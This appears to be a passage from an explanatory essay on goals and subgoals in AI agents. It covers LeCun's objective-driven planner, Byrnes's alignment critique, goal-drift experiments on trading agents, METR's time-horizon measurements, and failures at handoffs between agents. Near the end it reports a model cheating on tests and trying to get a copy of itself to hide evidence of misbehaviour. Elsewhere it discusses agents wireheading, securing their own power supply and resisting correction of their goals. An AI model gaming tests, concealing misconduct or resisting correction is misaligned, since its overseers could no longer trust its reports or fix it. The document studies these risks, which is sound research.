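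Wentworth and Lorell's cook keeps the cake in mind throughout, but a feudal worker is rewarded only for carrying out its order. If the order is to get cocoa, that is the worker's top-level goal, and breaking eggs doesn't reduce its reward. So Wentworth and Lorell's argument holds when the agent pursuing a subgoal still considers the parent goal, and Demski and Garrabrant's worry applies when designers remove the parent goal to make the worker's problem smaller. To avoid breaking the eggs, even a cook who remembers the cake has to predict that rushing will break them.

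A manager may not need to pass down the whole parent goal with an order. In the two-door room, the worker needed only two numbers to account for the rest of the journey. The same method could protect the vial. If arriving on the ward is worth 100 with the vial intact and 0 with it broken, a worker given these values has a reason to slow down.

The list of values can grow quickly. If an action might damage any of ten things, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of damage. Ten separate penalties would be enough if each thing mattered independently of the others, but someone would still have to think of all ten. This is easier if a few widely useful resources account for most of what matters, as Wentworth and Lorell suppose in their restaurant example. A list of such resources is less likely to cover an insulin vial, which matters to only one errand.

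The implicit demand also covers only subgoals that serve the same top-level goal. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a chef devoted to the restaurant might not mind harming a taxi driver in another city. They suggest going further and building an AI with only instrumental goals and no top-level goal, which would try not to obstruct the subgoals that most people share. They hope that such an AI would be "corrigible", roughly meaning that it would let people inspect and correct it.

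Removing the top-level goal would also remove a way of settling conflicts. If two chefs need the only oven at the same time, they can ask which dish matters more to the restaurant. An AI with no top-level goal would need some other way to decide. Wentworth and Lorell propose the idea as a research direction and report no experiments. One test they suggest is to train a system to solve tasks alongside many copies of itself and see what kind of goals it learns.

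## LeCun's objective-driven AI: plans built on a learned model of the world

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, workers learn by practice to carry out their managers' orders. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants agents to plan at every level instead. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that learns a model of the world, uses it to predict where each plan would lead, and picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Like the agent in *Creating Friendly AI*, it judges actions by their predicted results, but it learns the links between actions and results from data such as video.

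### How the agent chooses a plan

A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. The cost module scores each predicted state, with higher scores for worse states, and adds up the scores. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total and repeats this until it settles on a plan. The system then carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again.

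The cost of a state has two parts:

cost = intrinsic cost + critic's estimate

The designers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, which measures how bad a state is at that moment. For a robot, it might rise with damage, a low battery or the pain of a nearby person. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also includes violations of hard-coded rules of behaviour. The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost, so the agent doesn't have to simulate every plan to its end. If a low battery has often led to missed deliveries, the critic learns to add a cost to low-battery states. Its estimates serve the same function as desirability in a chain of subgoals.

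LeCun says that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, to prevent the agent's behaviour from drifting. But this cost is a weighted sum of several terms, and another module, the configurator, sets the weights to suit the task. Suppose that breaking a vial adds 10 to the cost of a hospital robot's plan and each minute of delay adds 1. The robot will accept up to ten minutes' delay to avoid a plan that is certain to break the vial. If the configurator cuts the weight on breakage to a tenth for an urgent errand, the robot will accept only one minute. Preventing drift therefore requires protecting the weights as well as the terms.

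Planning takes a lot of computation, so the agent can also train a fast policy to imitate its plans. The policy then acts without using the world model or the costs. It is a stored shortcut, like the habits in Yudkowsky's design, and it can go out of date in the same way.

### From New York to Paris

LeCun's agent has several levels, and the higher ones predict further ahead in less detail. The 2024 lecture *Objective-Driven AI* gives the example of travelling from an office at New York University to Paris. The top level's goal is to reduce the distance to Paris, and the first step of its plan is to get to the airport. The next level's goal is therefore to reduce the distance to the airport, and its plan is to go down to the street and take a taxi. Lower levels would plan each step and turn.

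The top level's "actions" are conditions that the level below has to meet for the top level's prediction to come true. LeCun notes that top-down planning is greedy and suggests adjusting the plans at all levels together. This might avoid errors like the one the robot made when it took the nearest door and then had a longer walk.

Levels also shorten the chain of predictions. In the same lecture, LeCun argues that language models can't be reliable, because the chance that a whole answer is correct shrinks with every word, as it did with every link in the hospital robot's errand. The same is true of a world model that predicts one small step at a time, unless it can recover from errors. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a prediction of 100 steps is right 37% of the time. A higher level that covers the same period in 10 steps is right 90% of the time, if it predicts each long step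 as reliably as the lower level predicts a short one.

### The claim of safety by construction

LeCun adds "guardrail objectives" to the task objective. These are immutable cost terms for harmful states, applied to every state in a plan and at every level. He says they can make such systems "safe by construction", because such an agent can act only by finding plans that satisfy its objectives.

He contrasts this with current AI agents. In April 2026 he said that almost none of them can predict the outcome of their actions and that this "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His claim about prediction seems too sweeping for problems with clear rules, such as the planning tasks on which Gemini 3.1 Pro did well.

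If a guardrail is one cost among several, a large enough reduction in the others can outweigh it. Designers could instead exclude any plan that might break the vial, but every trip carries some risk, so they would have to decide how much risk the robot may take. A guardrail also applies only to predicted states, so it adds no cost if the world model wrongly predicts that the vial will survive a fast turn. The fast policy doesn't use guardrails, although it may have learned from plans that did.

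LeCun's lecture lists planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve, including how to prevent bad plans where the model is uncertain. The safety claim therefore applies to a design that nobody has completed yet.

### A robot arm guided by pictures

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested the world model and the planner on real robot arms. They trained a network on 22 million videos and images, then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The second network predicts a compressed description of the next image after each movement, rather than every pixel. LeCun calls this approach a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

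A person gives the system a picture of the goal. The system tries 800 possible movements in its model, finds those whose predicted views are closest to the picture, and samples new movements similar to them. After ten rounds, which take 16 seconds, the arm makes one movement and the system plans again.

To pick up an object and put it somewhere else, the system needs two more pictures, one of the arm grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. Without these subgoals it would have to plan much further ahead, because reaching for the object may at first make the view less like the final picture.

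Assran and colleagues compared the system with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements. Each system had ten trials per task in each of two laboratories that were new to it:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
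| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

They also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. It took four minutes per movement and failed every pick-and-place trial.

V-JEPA 2 succeeded more often at picking up and placing an object than at grasping alone, although the longer task includes a grasp. The success rates must therefore depend a good deal on how each test was set up, and 20 trials is a small sample. Assran and colleagues also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

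People still supplied the subgoals. The system worked toward the first picture for a fixed 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4, so it would move on to the second picture even if the arm had missed the cup. Shakey's PLANEX, by contrast, checked the facts before each action.

### Three levels in a maze

Newer systems generate their own subgoals. *FF-JEPA* (2026) trains a planner on successful demonstrations to propose subgoals at regular intervals, so nobody has to provide a picture of the goal. The planner produces each subgoal by imitating the demonstrations, not by searching through the consequences of reaching it.

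*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to LeCun's design. The team includes LeCun and others from AMI Labs, the company he set up to develop world models. Each level of the system learns its own description of the world and predicts further ahead than the level below. The top level plans towards the goal, and the first state in its plan becomes the target for the next level down.

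In the hardest navigation test that Zhang and colleagues ran, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. It succeeded 73% of the time when planning at three levels, compared with 18% at one level, and used less computing. To find out why, they tested a system that planned at one level but measured distance to the goal in the top level's description, and it succeeded 22% of the time. Another system, with three levels that all shared one description, did a little over half as well as the full system. Most of the gain therefore required both the extra levels and the different descriptions.

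More levels didn't always help. In a block-pushing task, the three-level system did poorly, probably because the recorded runs were short and left it with only 58% of the training data.

The higher levels save effort by discarding details they can't predict far ahead. In the maze, they kept the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs. In another test, they lost the position of an object that moved independently and sometimes jumped to a random place. The loss was harmless because the object was only a distraction. But if the object had been a person in a hospital corridor, a guardrail at the top level couldn't have protected that person, because the top level's description no longer contained their position. The lower levels would still represent the person, but these levels plan only a short way ahead.

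Training can also discard information that planning needs. When Zhang and colleagues used videos of real robots in many different rooms, the network learned to represent the room, which was easy to predict, but not the robot's arm. Planning failed completely until they added a training term that required the network to infer the action taken between two images. They tested the plans only by comparing them with recorded movements, not on a physical robot.

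In both V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA, the planner minimizes only the distance to a goal or subgoal. Neither includes guardrails, so their results don't test LeCun's claim about safety.

### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose the hospital robot compares 100 plans that are all truly worth 0. Its predictions are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will seem worth about 2.5, because the robot picks the plan it overestimates most. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the "optimizer's curse" in 2006.

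The overestimate grows with the width of the search and the number of links in each plan. If the errors of the links are independent and add up, a plan with 4 links has twice the typical error of a plan with one, and a plan with 16 links has four times as much:

| Plans compared | 1 link | 4 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 15.4 |

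If the errors in a plan's links all go in the same direction, the overestimate grows faster, in proportion to the number of links. An error that affects every plan equally does no harm, because it doesn't change which plan looks best.

An overestimate needn't lead to a bad choice. If the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 will appear to be worth 3.5 but really be worth about 1.8. That is still much better than a plan picked at random, and a wider search would on average find an even better one.

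A wider search can make the result worse when the model makes larger errors about unfamiliar plans. Suppose the robot correctly predicts that a familiar route is worth 1. It also considers unfamiliar routes that are each worth −5, and its predictions for these have errors with a standard deviation of 3. An unfamiliar route looks better than the familiar one if the robot overestimates its value by more than 6, which happens 2.3% of the time. The robot has a 21% chance of choosing an unfamiliar route if it considers 10 of them, and a 90% chance if it considers 100.

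### Penalties, several models and short plans

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's predicted worth. LeCun suggests something similar, which is to have the world model predict several possible outcomes and choose a plan whose cost is low on average and doesn't vary much. The following table shows how often the robot would choose a strange route with different penalties:

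| Strange routes considered | No penalty | Penalty of 1 standard deviation | Penalty of 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 90% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 74% | 3% |

A penalty large enough for a narrow search may therefore be too small for a wide one. But a larger penalty makes the robot reject unfamiliar routes that really are better.

The penalty works only if the agent can tell where its predictions are unreliable. A robot that is certain the goods lift leads to the patient will predict the same outcome every time, so it will apply no penalty. Training several models can help, because where they disagree, at least one must be wrong. Averaging their predictions also reduces random errors. With five models whose errors are independent, the best-looking of 100 worthless plans appears to be worth 1.1 instead of 2.5. If half the variance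 in their errors is common to all five, the figure is 1.9. Models trained on the same records may share many errors, and none would learn about the locked storeroom if the records left it out.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, LeCun says that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their predictions are. He wants them to use this ability for curiosity, by trying actions with uncertain outcomes and correcting the model afterwards, as babies do when they drop toys from a high chair. A penalty for uncertainty discourages these actions. An agent could explore when mistakes do little harm, as with dropping a toy, and be cautious when they could do more, as with dropping a vial of insulin, but it would need a reliable way to tell these situations apart.

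Designers can also restrict the search to actions like those the model was trained on. Assran and colleagues limited each movement of the arm to about 13 centimetres because larger movements were rare in the training data.

Short plans have fewer links, and planning again after each action lets the agent correct an error before it builds up. In the maze experiment, dividing the journey among three levels raised success from 22% to 73%, though not all of this gain came from better predictions. Zhang and colleagues also found that the distance to a nearby subgoal fell much more steadily along a good route than the distance to the final goal did, which makes the search easier.

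However, replanning can't repair a broken vial. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead makes fewer prediction errors but is more likely to miss later side effects, so short plans can make subgoal stomps more common unless a higher level checks for them.

### Would the fixed costs produce the intended motives?

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes argues that even a perfect world model wouldn't help if the costs were wrong. He says nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would reliably make a capable agent kind or easy to control.

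Some of the costs LeCun suggests could make the agent harder to control. If a low battery is an intrinsic cost, an agent that predicts people might not recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Costs for pain and boredom create similar incentives. Designers could leave these costs out, but Byrnes thinks curiosity may be necessary for the agent to work at all. He adds that a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, also gives the agent convergent subgoals such as survival.

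LeCun's paper also suggests making the agent's cost fall when people nearby are happy or praise it. It doesn't explain how, so Byrnes imagines a method. People score video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, a network learns to reproduce the scores, and the designers freeze this network and build it into the intrinsic cost. An agent could then achieve a very low cost by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thank it for more. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect that an agent wouldn't do something like this, though he doesn't say it necessarily would.

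The frozen network may misjudge scenes unlike the ones that people scored. In another of Byrnes's examples, an agent notices that films of happy people lower its cost, so it starts making its own and finds that certain odd textures lower the cost further. This is wireheading, and accurate prediction makes it worse. Freezing the network stops the agent from rewriting it, but the agent can still show it misleading images.

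The critic can also be wrong about plans unlike anything in the agent's experience. An agent that considers a very wide range of plans, including plans to invent new technologies, will tend to find some that the critic wrongly rates as excellent. This is the optimizer's curse again, with the errors coming from the critic. A more accurate critic would prevent it by predicting the high intrinsic cost that these plans actually lead to.

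One reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the architecture that might solve these problems. It also recommends studying the design even if nobody intends to build it, as practice for finding faults in safety proposals written by AI systems.

LeCun doesn't appear to have answered Byrnes directly. In his 2024 lecture, he says developers will align such systems through trial and error and tests in closed environments, and he compares designing their objectives to making laws. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he also compares the problem to aircraft safety, which depends on careful engineering and regulation.

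Both comparisons rely on people finding faults and correcting them, but LeCun says in his 2022 paper that the intrinsic cost must not be open to outside modification. Designers could presumably correct it between versions of the agent, but the agent would have a reason to resist, like any planner that protects its current goal. The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect. A planner that compares thousands of plans will favour any that score well because of a fault in a guardrail, whereas turbulence isn't directed at the weakest part of a wing.

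## Language-model agents on long and divided tasks

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the model in a loop. The program gives the model a text, the model writes the next action, such as a web search or a purchase, and the program carries out the action and adds the result to the text. This growing text is the agent's context. Only the context and what the model learned in training guide the agent's actions. Unlike LeCun's planner, the agent does not score every plan against costs that its designers built in.

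The top-level goal is a passage in the context, usually in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. Subgoals are passages the model writes, often as a to-do list. A model running the hospital robot might read "deliver the insulin to ward 6 by eight" and write "charge battery, take lift, go to ward". No stored link or number connects the charging to the delivery. Before each action, the model rereads the list, along with the record of everything that has happened since, and writes text that its training makes likely to follow.

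Suppose a nurse then reports that the patient has gone home. "Charge battery" stays on the list unchanged. The model may well cross it off, because it can reason in writing about why the battery needed to be full. But the design doesn't require this check, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would follow the chain of goals to the top before any major action.

The context also records what the agent has done so far. Language models learn by continuing texts, so a long run of similar actions can make another one more likely. An agent that has spent a long time on a subgoal might therefore keep pursuing it after it has served its purpose. By contrast, a planner that calculates its actions from its goal has no more reason to charge the battery just because it has often done so before.

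### A subgoal with a finishing line

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this in a simulated stock market. The agent manages a portfolio for an imaginary firm, Apex Capital. Each quarter, it receives prices, news and a budget, and uses software tools to buy and sell stocks. One group of stocks serves the goal of high profits and the other serves the goal of low emissions, so each purchase shows which goal the agent is following.

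In the main test, the system prompt told the agent to minimise emissions, but to begin by maximising profit as a step towards that goal. Once the firm's assets passed a set value, such as $5 billion, the agent was supposed to return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The researchers fixed the quarter in which assets would pass that value, whatever the agent bought, but the agent had to check the firm's assets and notice the change. They made sure that it finished the profit phase with more than 95% of its portfolio in profitable stocks, then watched it for ten quarters.

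Purchases and sales have separate scores. The purchase score compares two runs, one with a profit phase and one without. An agent that puts 90% of its available money into low-emission stocks without a profit phase, and 65% after one, scores 0.25. The sales score makes the same comparison for the share of the portfolio still in profitable stocks at the end. On both scales, 0 means no drift and 1 is the maximum.

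Arike and colleagues tested two models from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and two from OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All four drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64, when its context exceeded 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchase score was zero in all its 240 runs.

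The agents were generally worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's purchases, for example, were almost all correct, but it kept more of its old stocks the longer the profit phase had lasted.

In a simpler test, the agents had a single goal throughout. For 30 quarters they received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but never told them to switch. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, purchase scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst. All the models drifted much less when the prompt added that this was their "one and only goal". The main test always used this stronger wording, and three of the four models still drifted substantially. So the stronger wording was better at preventing drift caused by other people's arguments than drift caused by the agents' own past behaviour.

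### Distance or repetition

An agent might drift because its instructions are far back in the text, or because the text since then contains many examples of it doing something else. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these causes by replacing the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. The instructions were just as far back, but most of the drift disappeared.

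They then restored the messages to the agent and replaced each of its replies with a meaningless sentence. An agent that copied this pattern would write nonsense and make no trades. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, and the models that had drifted most in the main test tended to be the most affected. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers call the result only suggestive.

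In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini took over from each other at the end of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Sonnet's record than when it continued its own. Sonnet bought the wrong stocks for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's record. A large difference between the two models remained, so the record explains only part of the drift.

### Newer models and inherited drift

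Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran similar tests on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They kept GPT-4o mini for comparison. Their score describes the portfolio in a single quarter:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total money

If the agent has invested everything, this score is the share held in the wrong stocks. Arike and colleagues had added up purchases over time, but an agent can bring this score back to zero by correcting its mistakes.

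| Test | Which models stayed on the assigned goal |
|---|---|
| 30 quarters of emails and news favouring the other goal | All except GPT-4o mini |
| Taking over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters | Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini did so consistently |
| Returning to the main goal after 32 quarters on a subgoal | Most drifted a little; Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted more |
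| Taking over from GPT-4o mini after it had failed to return | Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters |

Outside pressure therefore has much less effect on newer models. The researchers had made the prompt even more explicit than before, which may account for some of the improvement, but GPT-4o mini still drifted with the same prompt. It is less clear that drift after a long subgoal has shrunk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble in a test similar to one its predecessor had almost passed, but the results can't be compared directly because Menon and colleagues reversed the roles of profit and emissions and used a different score. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the stronger agents of late 2026.

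The newer models usually recognised when the subgoal had ended. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, many correctly put each new budget into profitable stocks but didn't sell the low-emission stocks already in the portfolio. A planner that re-evaluated every holding against its current goal would have sold them.

In another test, the researchers replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal after 15 quarters, without telling the agent. The agent's earlier actions now contradicted its instructions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. But the version of Sonnet that reasons in writing before it acts usually switched, perhaps because writing out its reasons led it to consult the goal again.

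Menon and colleagues also tested whether models that obey the system prompt over a conflicting user message also resist drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini did both. Qwen3-235B came next in obeying the system prompt but drifted in several tests, while the Gemini models often followed the user and drifted less. Training a model to rank its instructions may therefore not be enough to prevent drift.

### How success falls with the length of a task

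Drift is only one reason agents fail at long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures reliability more broadly by giving agents software tasks and timing how long skilled people take to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each model's 50% horizon, the length of task that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long people take, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster.

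Ord explained METR's early results by a constant failure rate, which means that each minute of human work carries the same risk of ending the attempt. The 50% horizon, h, is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance:

chance of completing a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

This chance is 80% when t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h. So the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

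Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, didn't fit this prediction. On METR's original set of tasks it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio is 0.09, while a constant rate would have given an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR fits a different curve, in which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. The two horizons are enough to work out the rest of that curve:

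| Length of task | Chance of success at a constant failure rate | Chance of success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.8% | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 19 hours | 6% | 31% |

On METR's curve, the model is worse at short tasks and much better at very long ones than a constant rate implies.

One possible reason is that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds, for instance because an agent that has understood the problem is less likely to go wrong later. Ord came to this view in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a curve in which the risk can change over time. In that curve, the 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/k) times the 50% horizon, where k is 1 for a constant risk and below 1 for a falling one. Hamilton found a k of about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15, or an 80% horizon of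 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is closer but still too long. Ord said he was puzzled, because Opus 4.5's k was similar to that of other agents. He noted that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's, and that the data can't show which curve is right.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and bad measurements

The same pattern can appear even when the risk of failure is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on the harder half of its tasks and 50 hours on the rest. Its overall chance of success falls to 80% at 22 minutes, mainly because it fails hard tasks, and to 50% at 147 minutes. The ratio of the first time to the second is 0.15.

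METR's results suggest that an agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and sometimes succeeds at the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task were a coin toss, all six runs would agree on only about 3% of tasks, but they agree on about two-thirds. An agent's overall success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a retry will help with a particular task.

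Part of the gap also comes from the way METR fits its curves. METR (2026) explains in a March note that its curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. A few unexpected failures on them flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this by counting every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its record had improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

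Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR has to estimate some of these times, and it calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. If a task labelled 20 minutes really takes 2 hours, failing it counts as a failure on a short task. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the times, measuring the effect, and extrapolating back to no noise:

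| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Corrected for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |
| Also allowing for a few failures on any task, however easy | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 0.20 |
| Corrected for noise, using only unpublished tasks | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 0.19 |

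The newer data thus give almost the same uncorrected ratio for Opus 4.6 as the original suite gave for Opus 4.5, but METR's corrections roughly double it. METR warns against relying on the exact figures. The correction is very uncertain, and long tasks are scarce. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite to include 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but had timed people on only 5 of them.

The original figures for Opus 4.5 also contained an error. Until March 2026, a setting in METR's software made every curve slightly too flat, which generally lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. A constant failure rate would still give a ratio of 0.32 between the 80% and 50% horizons, so neither this error nor the noise seems to explain the whole gap.

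### Running the same task twice

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's can't show whether the risk falls during a task. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in every case above, the same curve can come from tasks with a falling, constant or rising risk, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

Repeated runs can show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task, since both involve two hours of the same risk. This holds even if some tasks are riskier than others, as long as the mix is the same at every length. The 50% horizon for two successes should then be half the ordinary one. It shrinks by more than half if the risk is highest at the start, because two runs go through the riskiest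 part twice, and by less than half if the risk rises during the task.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. The horizon typically shrank by a factor of about 1.4 for the ten most capable models on the newer suite, and by about 1.3 for the five on the original suite. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence that the risk was falling for any model, and the results for the five models on the original suite pointed to a rising risk. A rising risk would fit Sinha and colleagues' finding that models make more errors once their context contains their own earlier errors.

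The evidence for a rising risk is fragile, however. On the newer suite, it disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed with real people. A technical fault that makes several runs fail together could also look like a rising risk, though comparing runs from different days or batches partly solves this. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. If long tasks are instead harder for the agent from the start, its failures would look the same. Zhao suggests giving agents shorter and longer versions of the same task, which METR's data don't include.

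### What gets lost in handoffs and summaries

An agent working alone has its goal somewhere in its context, but an agent that takes over part of a job may see only the instructions it receives. Suppose a user asks for insulin to be delivered to ward 6 by eight without waking anyone on ward 5. The main agent asks another agent for the quickest route to ward 6, which goes through ward 5. The route agent did what it was asked, but the main agent had passed on the subgoal without the user's constraint.

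Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied records of such systems at work and sorted their failures into 14 types, under three headings. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of failures under each heading, from more than 200 records of seven systems. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches the headings to places where someone could check the work:

| Kind of failure | Share | Where to check |
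|---|---|---|
| Specification | 42% | The task and role that each agent receives |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | The handoffs between agents |
| Verification | 21% | The criteria for accepting the finished work |

These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often the systems failed. The percentages also depend on the version of the study. A language model labelled the 1,642 records in a later version, and *Maat* (2026) warns that this version's frequencies differ from earlier ones.

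The systems in the study had a common workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that each have a private context. Some familiar failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, can't occur with private contexts. Others get worse, including "scope distortion", the nearest equivalent of an agent disobeying its task specification. With or without a common workspace, the main agent can also delegate a task and then fail to use the result.

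*Maat* proposes that an ordinary program, not another language model, should check every handoff. The program would compare the output with the original requirements, look for missing information, and confirm that names and other details still match. These checks could catch an agent that dropped the vial's label number. They would catch the route through ward 5 only if someone had turned the user's request into a rule the program could test. *Maat* presents its list of checks as a design and doesn't claim to have solved all 14 types of failure.

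A single agent can lose instructions in a similar way when its context fills up. Many systems then have the model summarise the older text and continue from the summary. The summary tends to cover what the agent has done and what it has to do next. An instruction such as "delete nothing until I confirm" is easy to leave out, because it isn't a step in the plan and may not have mattered yet. Later summaries can't restore a lost instruction, so if each summary has a 98% chance of keeping it, it has only about a 67% chance of surviving 20 summaries. Developers can avoid this by storing the user's instructions separately and adding them to the context unchanged after every summary.

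Menon and colleagues' experiments showed that a capable agent that inherits a weaker agent's full record may copy its mistakes. A summary such as "the profit phase is over, now cut emissions" would leave out dozens of examples of buying the wrong stocks, so it might reduce drift. At a handoff, an agent needs the goal, its limits and the current facts, but not necessarily a record of how another agent behaved.

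### When the agent cheats

The reliability measures above are valid only if a successful run means the agent did the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same basic setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the secret tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

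The model's 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures how well the model finds faults in tests. Leaving out the runs where it cheated removes all data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

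This is wireheading, like the hospital robot's false scan, but the test results can't show whether the model was aiming at the score itself. In its August 2026 report on the July security incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation was scored.

METR's June evaluation focused on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities rather than its goals. It also mentions incidents, reported by OpenAI, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI detected and shared such incidents, because this suggests OpenAI would notice more serious problems. But METR adds that if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, that model might only have learned to hide it better. OpenAI had the right to review the evaluation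 before publication, and METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Which goal does the model hold?

The same cheating could have several causes. The model's goal may be to get a high score. Its goal may be to do what the user asked, which it mistakes for passing the tests. Or it may have no lasting goal of either kind, only a habit of exploiting tests, learned because training rewarded it.

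A researcher could tell the model that nobody will run the tests and that the user needs a working program. A model that wanted a high score and a model that had misunderstood the request should both then lose interest in the tests, but only the second would have a reason to put the effort into the program. The result might still be inconclusive, because METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about its evaluation environment, so the model might not believe the researcher. METR also thinks the wording of a task can affect how often models cheat. Clearer wording could reduce cheating by correcting a misunderstanding or by making the model expect to get caught.

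The trading experiments leave a similar doubt. Arike and colleagues chose to study behaviour and made no claims about the models' internal states. They did ask each model at the end which goal it was following, and the answers largely agreed with its trades. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did in most runs. But a model produces its answer from the same context as its trades. If that context contains dozens of quarters of profitable purchases, the model might name profit as its goal simply because that describes the text.

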